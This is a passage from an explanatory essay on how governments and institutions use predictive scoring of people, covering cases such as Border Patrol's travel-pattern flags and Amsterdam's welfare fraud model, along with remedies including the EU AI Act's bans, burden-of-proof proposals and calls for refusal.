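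The Ministry of Justice's *Target variable definition* counts 58 offences as "homicide". These include murder and manslaughter, but also offences that don't require a death, such as grievous bodily harm without intent, intentional strangulation, arson that endangers life, and possessing a gun with intent to damage property. The analysts wanted to capture near-misses as well as deaths. Yet they left out causing death by dangerous driving, although it always involves a death, because they thought such drivers differ from other offenders and would make a model less accurate.

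The wider definition can make a model look far better. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 people on probation will kill someone, and 2,000 will commit at least one of the 58 offences. Suppose also that a model correctly flags 80 per cent of whichever group it is trained to find and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| Target | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing someone | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
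| Any of the 58 offences | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |

The second model could be quite useful for planning supervision. But a probation officer who reads its flag as "25 per cent likely to kill" will overestimate the danger many times over.

The ministry expected to finish the work by the end of 2024. That October, the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024) confirmed that nobody had carried out an internal review. Nobody is known to have been harmed by a score, so the failure so far is in the choice of category to predict. Higher accuracy would not correct this, because the model would still be predicting the wrong thing.

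British officials already use the Offender Assessment System, OASys, to score more than 1,300 people a day, according to a second report by Statewatch. Its role is similar to that of COMPAS in American courts. Statewatch calls it AI, but *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a structured assessment with statistical scoring and no AI. Some prisoners told Statewatch that they had been unable to correct false entries in their files, which is a problem whether or not OASys counts as AI. The Ministry of Justice's own research found that the predictions worked less well for Black offenders and those of mixed ethnicity than for white offenders. The ministry planned to replace OASys during 2026 with a new system that could later accommodate more AI.

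### Early warning as an offer of help

The same ministry is now considering whether data could direct support to children before they get into trouble. The Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026) gives the supporters' best argument, that a warning need not lead to punishment. A teacher and a social worker who each know something about a child's situation might act sooner if they could combine what they know.

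To show what is at stake, the ministry points out that 80 per cent of prolific adult offenders got their first caution or conviction as children. But we can't infer from this how likely a cautioned child is to become a prolific offender. For example, if 800 of 1,000 prolific offenders started that way, and 20,000 children got a caution or conviction over the same years, only 4 per cent of those children became prolific offenders.

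At their first meeting, in June 2026, members of the ministry's advisory panel said that children change quickly, especially between 11 and 15, so trends in earlier data may not continue. They also worried that calling poverty or a disability a "risk factor" would lead people to see a child who needs help as one to watch. Some asked whether services would have the staff to act on a warning. Chicago's experience suggests they were right to ask this before anyone built a model.

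### Flagged for the route they drove

An Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), revealed that the US Border Patrol monitors ordinary roads for suspicious journeys. Cameras photograph number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on where they came from, where they went and which route they took. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car, which officers call a "whisper stop". The police find a legal excuse, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener, and usually don't tell the driver about the tip.

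The network reaches far beyond the border. Tau and Burke found one camera near Phoenix, more than 120 miles from Mexico, and others around Detroit. Border Patrol has hidden many of its cameras in traffic barrels. It has also used cameras belonging to other agencies and private companies.

Alek Schott, from Houston, spent a night in a hotel about 80 miles from the border in 2022, met a colleague and drove to a business meeting. Border Patrol asked sheriff's deputies to stop him on his way home. They held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo drove parcels to Mexico for a small haulage company. Police in Texas found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which customers had paid for deliveries. Prosecutors never charged him. His employer spent about $20,000 on lawyers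 to clear his name and recover the trailer.

Nobody has published a reliable measure of how often the flags are right. A former agent who worked on the programme in California claimed an 85 per cent success rate at finding contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another area knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's car said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers took to mean that most searches find nothing.

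The deputy's figure is easy to believe because smugglers are presumably rare among the millions of drivers the programme scans, so even a good pattern would flag mostly innocent people, as with benefit fraud. An experienced agent could do much better than the pattern alone by choosing carefully among the flagged cars, so the 85 per cent may also be true of his own stops.

Secrecy makes the question hard to settle. If a deputy records a whisper stop as a speeding stop and finds nothing, no record shows that the prediction was wrong, whereas a drug seizure produces a case file. An agency that later judged its algorithm by those files would see mostly successes. The drivers cannot correct the record either, because they do not know a prediction was involved.

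Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Border Patrol's parent agency, replied that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that it does so under a strict policy framework and within the constitution. It refused to give details, citing national security. One former official said agents had always worked in a similar way, forming hunches about likely smuggling routes and then finding a lawful reason to stop a car. This is a fair defence of the reasoning, since police have always relied on generalisations. But the cameras record the journeys of everyone who passes them, in case one later looks suspicious, while an agent can only follow a hunch about cars he is there to see.

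Senator Ed Markey told CBP to "immediately cease" the monitoring, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm That Uncovered Federal Border Surveillance Scheme* (2025). But the programme was about to grow, as CBP was due to receive more than $2.7 billion for border surveillance, including AI. The institute represents Schott, whose lawsuit was still in progress at the time.

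This case has problems at every stage. Ordinary behaviour, such as taking short trips, renting cars and using back roads, counts as suspicious. The forecast has not been publicly tested, and the response includes long searches and attempts to seize people's money. Better accuracy would have spared Schott his hour at the roadside, but the government would still store the movements of just as many innocent people, because the algorithm needs those records to learn what a normal journey looks like.

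### Bank records and address scores

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* disclosed that Border Patrol also runs Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. The teams analyse people's financial activity and pass names to local police, even when the teams suspect no particular crime. 404 Media learned of them from Kyle Olson, who had been stopped by the Montana Highway Patrol, supposedly for an obstructed number plate. Prosecutors later gave him a document in which a Border Patrol agent described seeing financial patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity".

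The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* adds that Olson did have cannabis products in the car. They came from his job at a licensed cannabis farm in California, and he was driving home to Wisconsin. Police charged him with driving under the influence.

The flag had some basis, since a person paid by a cannabis farm may well have finances that resemble a drug dealer's, and taking cannabis across state lines is generally a federal offence even when the farm is legal. Olson's case tests the critics' view better than Schott's, because here they have to object to a search that found drugs. They object that the government went through a man's finances and then gave him a false reason for stopping him. One successful search also doesn't show how many others found nothing.

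CBP told 404 Media that it uses "intelligence-informed analysis" in line with the law and privacy protections. It declined to say which financial records it monitors or whether it had a warrant. In *Predictive policing*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Cushing and Masnick go further than the evidence when they describe agencies feeding bank records to an algorithm in bulk. The agent's document describes a person reviewing databases. The published extracts do not establish whether software picked Olson out first.

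It is clearer how much officers rely on other American systems. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) discusses ELITE, which Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It maps people whom ICE might deport and gives each address a confidence score. An ICE officer testified about a raid in Oregon that had started from an ELITE lead, and admitted that he did not know what evidence the system's recommendations were based on. ELITE predicts where people live, which is a matter of fact, so better accuracy would prevent some raids on the wrong home. But the officer would still be unable to tell a court why he chose that neighbourhood.

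### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. An algorithm caused only part of the damage, though critics of automated welfare often cite the case.

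From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past applications for childcare benefits to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International found that the model discriminated by giving parents without Dutch nationality higher scores, and that officials got no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

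Many parents came under suspicion in another way, which did not require a model. When investigators believed that a childminding agency was fraudulent, they also treated its customers as suspects and stopped their payments.

Officials and judges interpreted the law so strictly that small errors led to ruinous debts. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. If a mother received €10,000 in benefit and had to contribute €1,000, but could prove that she had paid only €800, the tax authority demanded the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Officials also decided that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in affordable instalments.

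A perfectly accurate model would not have prevented this. It would have stopped flagging parents whose paperwork was in order, and it would have used nationality only if that helped predict errors. But it would have found every mother with €200 missing, and officials would have taken €10,000 from each. The category was partly to blame because it combined honest mistakes with fraud, but the worst failure was how officials responded.

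### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's officials knew this history when they began designing the Smart Check software in 2019. They wanted it to help them investigate fewer welfare applicants, find mistakes in a larger share of those investigations, and treat groups fairly. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Staff would investigate any application that scored above 0.56, and might ask for bank statements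 or visit the applicant's home. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model with data that the city agreed to provide.

The first version gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
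| Flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, among all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and everyone else worse by the other three. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To close the gap, its data scientists trained the model with less weight on non-Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and more weight on those whose cases had not. They did the opposite for Western applicants.

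This worked on test applications. Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did and was better than staff at choosing cases. In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model.

| | Who was more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
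| Model before correction | Men (by 14%) and non-Dutch nationals (by about 30%) |
| Model after correction, in tests | Men, with the nationality gap mostly gone |
| Model after correction, in the live pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

The pilot also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags partly to the training data. More than half of the past cases in that data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. As a result, the cutoff for flagging an application was too low for ordinary applicants, though the city could have raised it.

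The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for instance, it would have wrongly flagged women about 22 per cent more often, but a gap that large would appear roughly one time in seven even if the model treated men and women alike. A larger pilot might have settled this, and the project's manager wanted another 12 months. The alderman in charge stopped the project in November 2023, after the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

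Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that stopping was also a choice. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. This is a strong reason to doubt that the city chose fairness over software, but it does not justify using the model, which failed the tests its own builders had set.

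Amsterdam's experiment failed mainly because of problems with the data and the forecast, and a much more accurate model would have met the city's aims. It might not have satisfied the Participation Council, a committee that included benefit recipients. The council had helped to get age removed from the model, but it still wanted the experiment stopped because it thought scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

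Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. Such a model would also classify people by their resemblance to others and make many mistakes, but most of them would only result in someone reading an unnecessary letter.

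## Bans, redesign and refusal

Amsterdam tried to repair its welfare model and then abandoned it. Most responses that critics propose fall between repair and abandonment, and each addresses a different objection. The mildest is to keep the software and change how an institution builds or uses it.

### Repairing the system

Choosing a better outcome for a model to predict addresses the complaint that its data measure the wrong thing. This can be easy when better records already exist. For example, researchers used diagnoses that hospitals already held to predict patients' illness instead of the cost of their care. Courts cannot do the same with re-arrest, because nobody has a better record of crime.

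Testing a model before use can reveal poor accuracy. In 2017 Epic, one of the largest American health technology companies, released a tool for predicting sepsis. The company claimed that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the tool would score the first higher 76 to 83 per cent of the time. Hundreds of American hospitals used it. Wang and colleagues recount that a 2021 study put the figure at 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and that Epic later stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version. A hospital could have checked the tool against its own past patients before doctors relied on it, though small hospitals may have too few cases for a good test. A tool that passes such a test may still predict the wrong thing, or do harm once people act on its predictions.

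Using forecasts to offer help makes their mistakes less serious, though it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate. A student wrongly predicted to drop out loses little if a tutor rings her. But the college needs enough tutors, and an offer of help is a safeguard only if people can turn it down, which is sometimes hard. Facebook's suicide-risk system, for example, can lead to a welfare check, in which police or other officials may turn up at someone's home. That could frighten a person who was never suicidal.

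Institutions can also avoid making decisions about individuals. A district can fund whole schools instead of individual pupils, and an auditor can use predicted gender to count groups without acting on anyone's label. But struggling pupils at prosperous schools then get nothing extra, and someone still has to choose which categories to count.

Partial lotteries address the complaint that small differences between scores are arbitrary. Suppose an employment office has 100 coaching places. Sixty people clearly need one, and another 80 have such similar scores that their order depends on which of several equally good models the office uses. The office coaches the 60 and draws lots among the 80 for the other 40 places. If the higher-ranked half of the 80 have a 32 per cent risk of long-term unemployment and the lower-ranked half 28 per cent, strict ranking would give places to an average of 12.8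 people who would otherwise become long-term unemployed. The lottery would give places to an average of 12, and all 80 would have an equal chance.

Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 that institutions should randomise when they use machine learning to allocate scarce goods. One reason is that employers using similar software may all reject the same applicant, whereas lotteries would give her a chance somewhere. A lottery can also serve as a trial. After Oregon drew names for a limited number of Medicaid places in 2008, economists compared winners with losers to measure the effects of the insurance. But few people would accept a draw to decide who goes to jail, and a court that cannot tell two defendants apart has better reason to release both than to draw lots.

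A right to contest a decision addresses the problem of false entries in a person's file, and partly addresses the objection that nobody heard their side. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a human to review many significant decisions that a computer made alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In 2025 it ruled that a customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a credit agency had used their data.

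Even with an explanation, people can only partly challenge a forecast. A borrower may be able to prove that she made a payment her file says she missed, but she cannot prove that she will repay the next loan. The reviewer must therefore be able to consider facts the model left out and overrule the model, which takes time. If software saves ten minutes on each of 10,000 decisions, it saves about 1,670 hours. If each appeal takes an hour, appeals by 5 per cent of people take 500 hours, but appeals by 20 per cent take 2,000 hours, more than the software saved.

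### Twenty-seven questions

Wang and colleagues published a rubric of 27 questions that builds on the seven flaws they identified. They wrote it both for people who want to resist a system and for people who want to deploy one. Activists can use it to challenge a developer's claims, and journalists can use it to see what might go wrong.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment, is a good test case for this kind of questioning. It predicts whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of several referrals within two years. Neither outcome directly measures maltreatment, because officials and courts decide on foster care and a referral is a report that somebody chose to make. A hostile neighbour could repeatedly report a family where there is no maltreatment, and a careful abuser might never be reported.

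Acting on a high score could help bring about the placement it predicts, because an investigation gives officials a chance to find reasons to remove the child. Parents may also stop asking the county for help if they believe that doing so will raise their family's score. The glitch in the tool's scores showed that families had no practical way to contest the result.

Questions about differences between groups helped lead Oregon to drop a similar tool in 2022, after critics published evidence of racial bias in the Allegheny one. But Allegheny's staff still have to screen the calls, and none of these answers shows that they would do it better without a score. To test this, the county would need to compare their decisions with and without the tool. Outsiders can answer such questions only if the developer discloses enough information.

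### Who has to prove what

An agency that relies on repairs can keep running a system until somebody finds a fault. Wang and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that a lack of evidence counts against the system. The change matters most for products whose developers disclose little, such as the life insurance system Velogica. Partial evidence of flaws is hardly a reason to stop using Velogica under the usual practice, but Wang and colleagues would treat the shortage of published evidence as a reason in itself.

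This deals with every objection that a developer could answer with evidence, including poor accuracy and a badly chosen target. It does not settle what would be a good enough answer to someone who objects to being judged by other people's behaviour. It could also block useful systems, because the best evidence that a system helps people often comes from using it. Regulators could allow a small randomised trial first, like the one that tested Georgia State's advising programme, but many towns and charities could not afford one.

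The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a milder approach and classes many of the systems that critics worry about as "high-risk". According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit. Fry (2025) explains in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that before selling such a system, a developer must identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, enter it in an EU database and sign a declaration that it conforms. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, but for most of these uses the developer also carries out the assessment.

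The high-risk rules have also been delayed. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest. Lawmakers cited the late standards when they amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They also allowed more organisations to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. That should make audits like Amsterdam's easier, but more organisations will hold the data.

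### What the EU has banned

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices. The Commission's first proposal would have banned social scoring but not emotion recognition, biometric categorisation or the prediction of individuals' crimes. Lawmakers added those later, and *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in protecting fundamental rights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that Article 5 bans particular practices rather than technologies, so the same software can be legal in a shop and illegal in an office.

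Four of the bans concern classifying people or forecasting what they will do.

| Practice | What the ban covers | Exception or limit | Probably still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Rating people on their behaviour or characteristics over time, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | Justified treatment in a related setting | A credit score that uses past repayments |
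| Crime prediction | Assessing the risk that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime | A re-offending score that uses convictions |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons | Inferring customers' emotions |
| Biometric categorisation | Using bodily data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, and some police uses | Guessing someone's gender or age |

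On 4 February 2025, the Commission published guidelines on the bans. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that authorities must assess each case individually.

Some social scoring clearly falls under the EU's ban. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) gives the examples of allocating school places by origin and reserving public services for people with a certain political affiliation. According to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, the ban also stops welfare agencies from scoring people on unrelated data such as race. The ban might have prevented the Dutch tax authority from using nationality to score parents. But it would probably not have stopped officials from demanding €10,000 over a missing €200, because they based that demand on their reading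 of benefits law, not on a score.

The ban is harder to apply to some existing systems. The European Parliament has published a written question to the Commission about whether the system used by Denmark's benefits agency counts as banned social scoring. The question described the definition as still unclear. Defenders of a fraud model that uses a claimant's past benefits to assess a new claim have a strong argument that the ban does not apply, because the model uses the data in the setting it came from.

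The law firm Freshfields says the crime prediction ban aims to make sure that people are judged on their actual behaviour. This is close to Eidelson's view that decision-makers should respect people's capacity to choose. The word "solely" in the legal text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces, narrows the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the guidelines set three conditions, all of which must hold: somebody markets or uses an AI system, the system assesses or predicts a person's risk of offending, and it does so only from profiling or personality traits. A tool like COMPAS also uses a defendant's criminal record, so it would probably count as high-risk but legal. Forecasts about places, like PredPol's, generally fall outside the ban because they do not assess a person.

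The emotion ban would stop employers from using webcams or voice recognition to track employees' feelings. It does not cover physical states such as tiredness, so a lorry can still warn a driver who is falling asleep. It also leaves a gap in recruitment, because it covers software that infers from an applicant's voice that she is nervous, but a vendor could argue that it does not cover software that rates her "suitability". Schools might also lose useful software, such as a program that tells a teacher which pupils are getting frustrated, even if the pupils want it.

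Of these bans, the one on biometric categorisation best fits the argument that correct labels can do harm. It forbids classifying people by sexual orientation however accurately it is done, so it protects a gay man whom an accurate classifier would expose. But it does not cover gender, so it does not apply to a toilet alarm or ticket machine that guesses who is a woman. Other laws might stop them, depending on the country and how they are used.

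Enforcement has barely begun. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) states that the rules on enforcing them would apply only from 2 August 2026. Denmark was the first member state to pass a law to implement the Act, in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. Its Agency for Digital Government had completed its first inspections for banned practices by September 2026, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). Telemarketing was one of the industries it inspected, a natural choice because call centres record their staff's voices and the law treats employees' emotions differently from customers'.

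In its report, the Commission also reviewed whether to extend the bans. Most of the member states at its consultation meeting saw no need, and only slightly more than 10 per cent of the 547 organisations and individuals who responded to a public consultation proposed new bans. Several of those respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in sensitive areas such as migration, where it is allowed but classed as high-risk. The Commission declined for the time being, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people. But those rules had not yet come into force, so the Commission was in effect requiring critics to provide evidence that nobody could have had.

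Lawmakers moved faster to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the older bans in Article 5.

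Fry objects more generally to regulating by risk, arguing that some harms are too uncertain to calculate and that decisions about which risks matter tend to reflect the interests of dominant groups. The list of bans gives the second claim some support, since it protects office workers and students from emotion recognition but not asylum seekers. However, campaigners did get several practices added to the list, which suggests that risk-based regulation can be adjusted.

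### American proposals and local bans

Stark and Hutson want American lawmakers to abolish physiognomic AI altogether, which would be a much broader ban than the EU's. They propose three ways to do this through existing kinds of law. Consumer protection law could treat such products as inherently unfair and deceptive, so that a seller could not defend its own version by arguing that it works. Biometric privacy laws could prohibit them. Civil rights law could ban them from places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. Stark and Hutson think procedures for fairness, accountability and transparency are unlikely to solve the problem.

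American judges already have some basis for rejecting this kind of evidence. Stark and Hutson quote a 1997 Supreme Court opinion in which Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that courts should exclude, as "junk science", testimony from a phrenologist who claimed to prove a defendant's future dangerousness from the shape of his skull. Excluding such evidence protects people in court, but not someone whose job application a computer has rejected.

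A ban like Stark and Hutson's would address both the scientific and the moral objections to reading character from faces. Its main drawback is their broad definition, which covers inferences about body composition and protected status as well as character. A law that used it could ban medical software that estimates a patient's body fat from a photograph, along with apps that tell a blind person the age or sex of the people nearby. Stark and Hutson discuss accessibility as a counterargument. A definition limited to inferences about character and future conduct would avoid most of the problem, but would not cover software that guesses sexual orientation.

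Existing city and state laws are narrower. Since 2021, Portland, Oregon, has banned private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public. The ban resembles Stark and Hutson's civil rights proposal, but it mainly covers identifying people, not guessing what they are like. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before they collect scans of people's faces, and it lets people sue companies that don't. An employer can still analyse an applicant's face if the applicant signs, and someone who needs the job may feel unable to refuse.

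In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its council can allow a particular system if peer-reviewed research supports it and the council finds that it will protect civil rights and not perpetuate bias. The law is therefore closer to Wang and colleagues' burden of proof than to abolition. It binds only the city, so it would not stop a federal agency from flagging drivers in the area.

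### What researchers should publish

A ban on using a system still allows researchers to study whether it could work. Andrews and colleagues want them to do this research more carefully, because a wrong theory about people can lead to a harmful policy or product. They argue that the standards for inferring something hidden, such as a disposition, depend on what is being studied. On this view, someone who claims to detect autism from photographs should meet the standards of autism research as well as those of computer science.

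One of their examples is a study by Kabir and colleagues, who trained neural networks to sort faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal". They reported 89.5 per cent accuracy on pictures from the web, but did not explain how they found the pictures or on what basis they labelled them. A reviewer could have rejected the paper for these omissions without deciding whether the topic was acceptable.

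Reviewers in machine learning may not think to ask what a score means. In a study included in Birhane's thesis, Birhane and colleagues identified 67 values promoted by highly cited papers from two leading conferences. The most common was performance. If reviewers mainly reward high scores, authors have little reason to check what those scores mean. In 2020 one of the conferences, NeurIPS, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, but an author can do this thoughtfully and still have worthless labels.

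In the same year, researchers at Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that they said could predict from a face whether someone was likely to be a criminal, with 80 per cent accuracy and no racial bias. More than 2,000 academics and others signed an open letter asking Springer Nature not to publish the study and all publishers to refuse similar work. Springer Nature replied that its reviewers had already rejected the paper.

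The second request raises a problem of academic freedom. Editors normally reject a paper if its method can't support its conclusion, but to reject every future paper on a subject, they would have to decide in advance that no method could work, and editors have sometimes been wrong about that. Such a ban also helps authors present themselves as victims of censorship. The philosopher Catherine Stinson, whom Stark and Hutson quote, thinks explaining what is wrong with such work will have more effect than using "phrenology" as an insult.

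Retractions can blur this difference. The journal that published Hashemi and Hall's study of criminal faces said it withdrew the paper because the researchers had not sought ethical approval to use people's biometric data. That was a fair reason, but readers of the notice would not learn that the software might have been detecting the type of photograph. Withdrawing a dataset, as MIT did with Tiny Images, can also make it harder to study the models trained on it.

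The hardest case is a study that is both sound and dangerous. Kosinski and Wang defended their work on sexual orientation as a warning, which would be useless if nobody could read it. A journal could publish the finding but ask the authors to withhold the trained model, which would slow imitators but not stop a competent government. Research norms also do not bind companies. Andrews and colleagues mention a product whose sellers told defence contractors that it could predict "pedophilia", "terrorism" and "bingo playing".

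### Starting with the people affected

Birhane proposes relational ethics, which begins before there is a model to test or ban. Birhane argues that when these systems fail, they harm marginalised people most, while the companies and universities that build them get most of the benefits. Designers should therefore start from the point of view of the people a system would affect most, put understanding before prediction, and treat bias as a sign of how a society works instead of as a deviation from some correct description. Machine learning changes relations between people, so in Birhane's view nobody can judge it only by how well it describes them.

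For example, a court that wanted to understand missed hearings would ask defendants why they miss them. Some might have no childcare or bus fare, and others might have forgotten the date. The court could then help with transport or send reminders without scoring anybody. This approach answers objections that better data would not, because the people affected have a say in how the category is defined and what the institution does about it.

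Consultation is slower than fitting a model to existing records, and some decisions, such as identifying which patients may have sepsis, cannot wait. The people affected may also disagree with each other. In a neighbourhood with many shootings, a man who fears the police might disagree with a mother who fears for her son about how a list like Chicago's should be used. Consultation also does little for people who cannot get an institution to act on their objections, as Amsterdam's Participation Council found when it asked the city to stop the welfare experiment.

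Dan McQuillan, a Goldsmiths lecturer who trained as a particle physicist, rejects AI much more completely. *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (McQuillan, 2023) argues that critics should stop mentioning AI's potential for good just to sound balanced, because its benefits are speculative and its harms are proven. He thinks that AI makes bureaucracies more thoughtless and devalues what people know about their own lives, and he calls applying statistics to individuals a misuse. He wants a movement to replace AI with community-controlled technology that encourages care and mutual aid.

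The claim about benefits is too strong. Georgia State's programme raised graduation rates in a randomised trial, and there is good evidence that statistical rules often forecast better than professionals. McQuillan is right that nobody can tell from a group's rate what one member will do, but caseworkers also generalise when they rely on their experience of previous claimants.

The main objection to both Birhane and McQuillan is that refusing a tool leaves in place the sorting that people already do. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, and New York's judges were making their own forecasts before anyone suggested using a model. Removing the software without changing anything else may only make the sorting harder to see.

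Birhane has a better reply to this than McQuillan. Asking what an institution needs to know can lead it to sort people less, with or without software. A benefits office could check claims at random. In the imaginary group of 1,000 claims, 50 of them fraudulent, a model found 40 frauds in 230 investigations. 230 random checks would find about 12, so the office would miss 28 more frauds. But every claimant would face the same chance of investigation, and the results would give an unbiased estimate of how common fraud is. Some offices would accept missing more frauds when payments are small, but not when they are large.

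McQuillan thinks that AI amplifies cruelty that already existed in the old bureaucracy, and he wants different institutions as well as different machines. But he does not explain how an employment office with 200 applicants for 100 coaching places should choose between them in the meantime.
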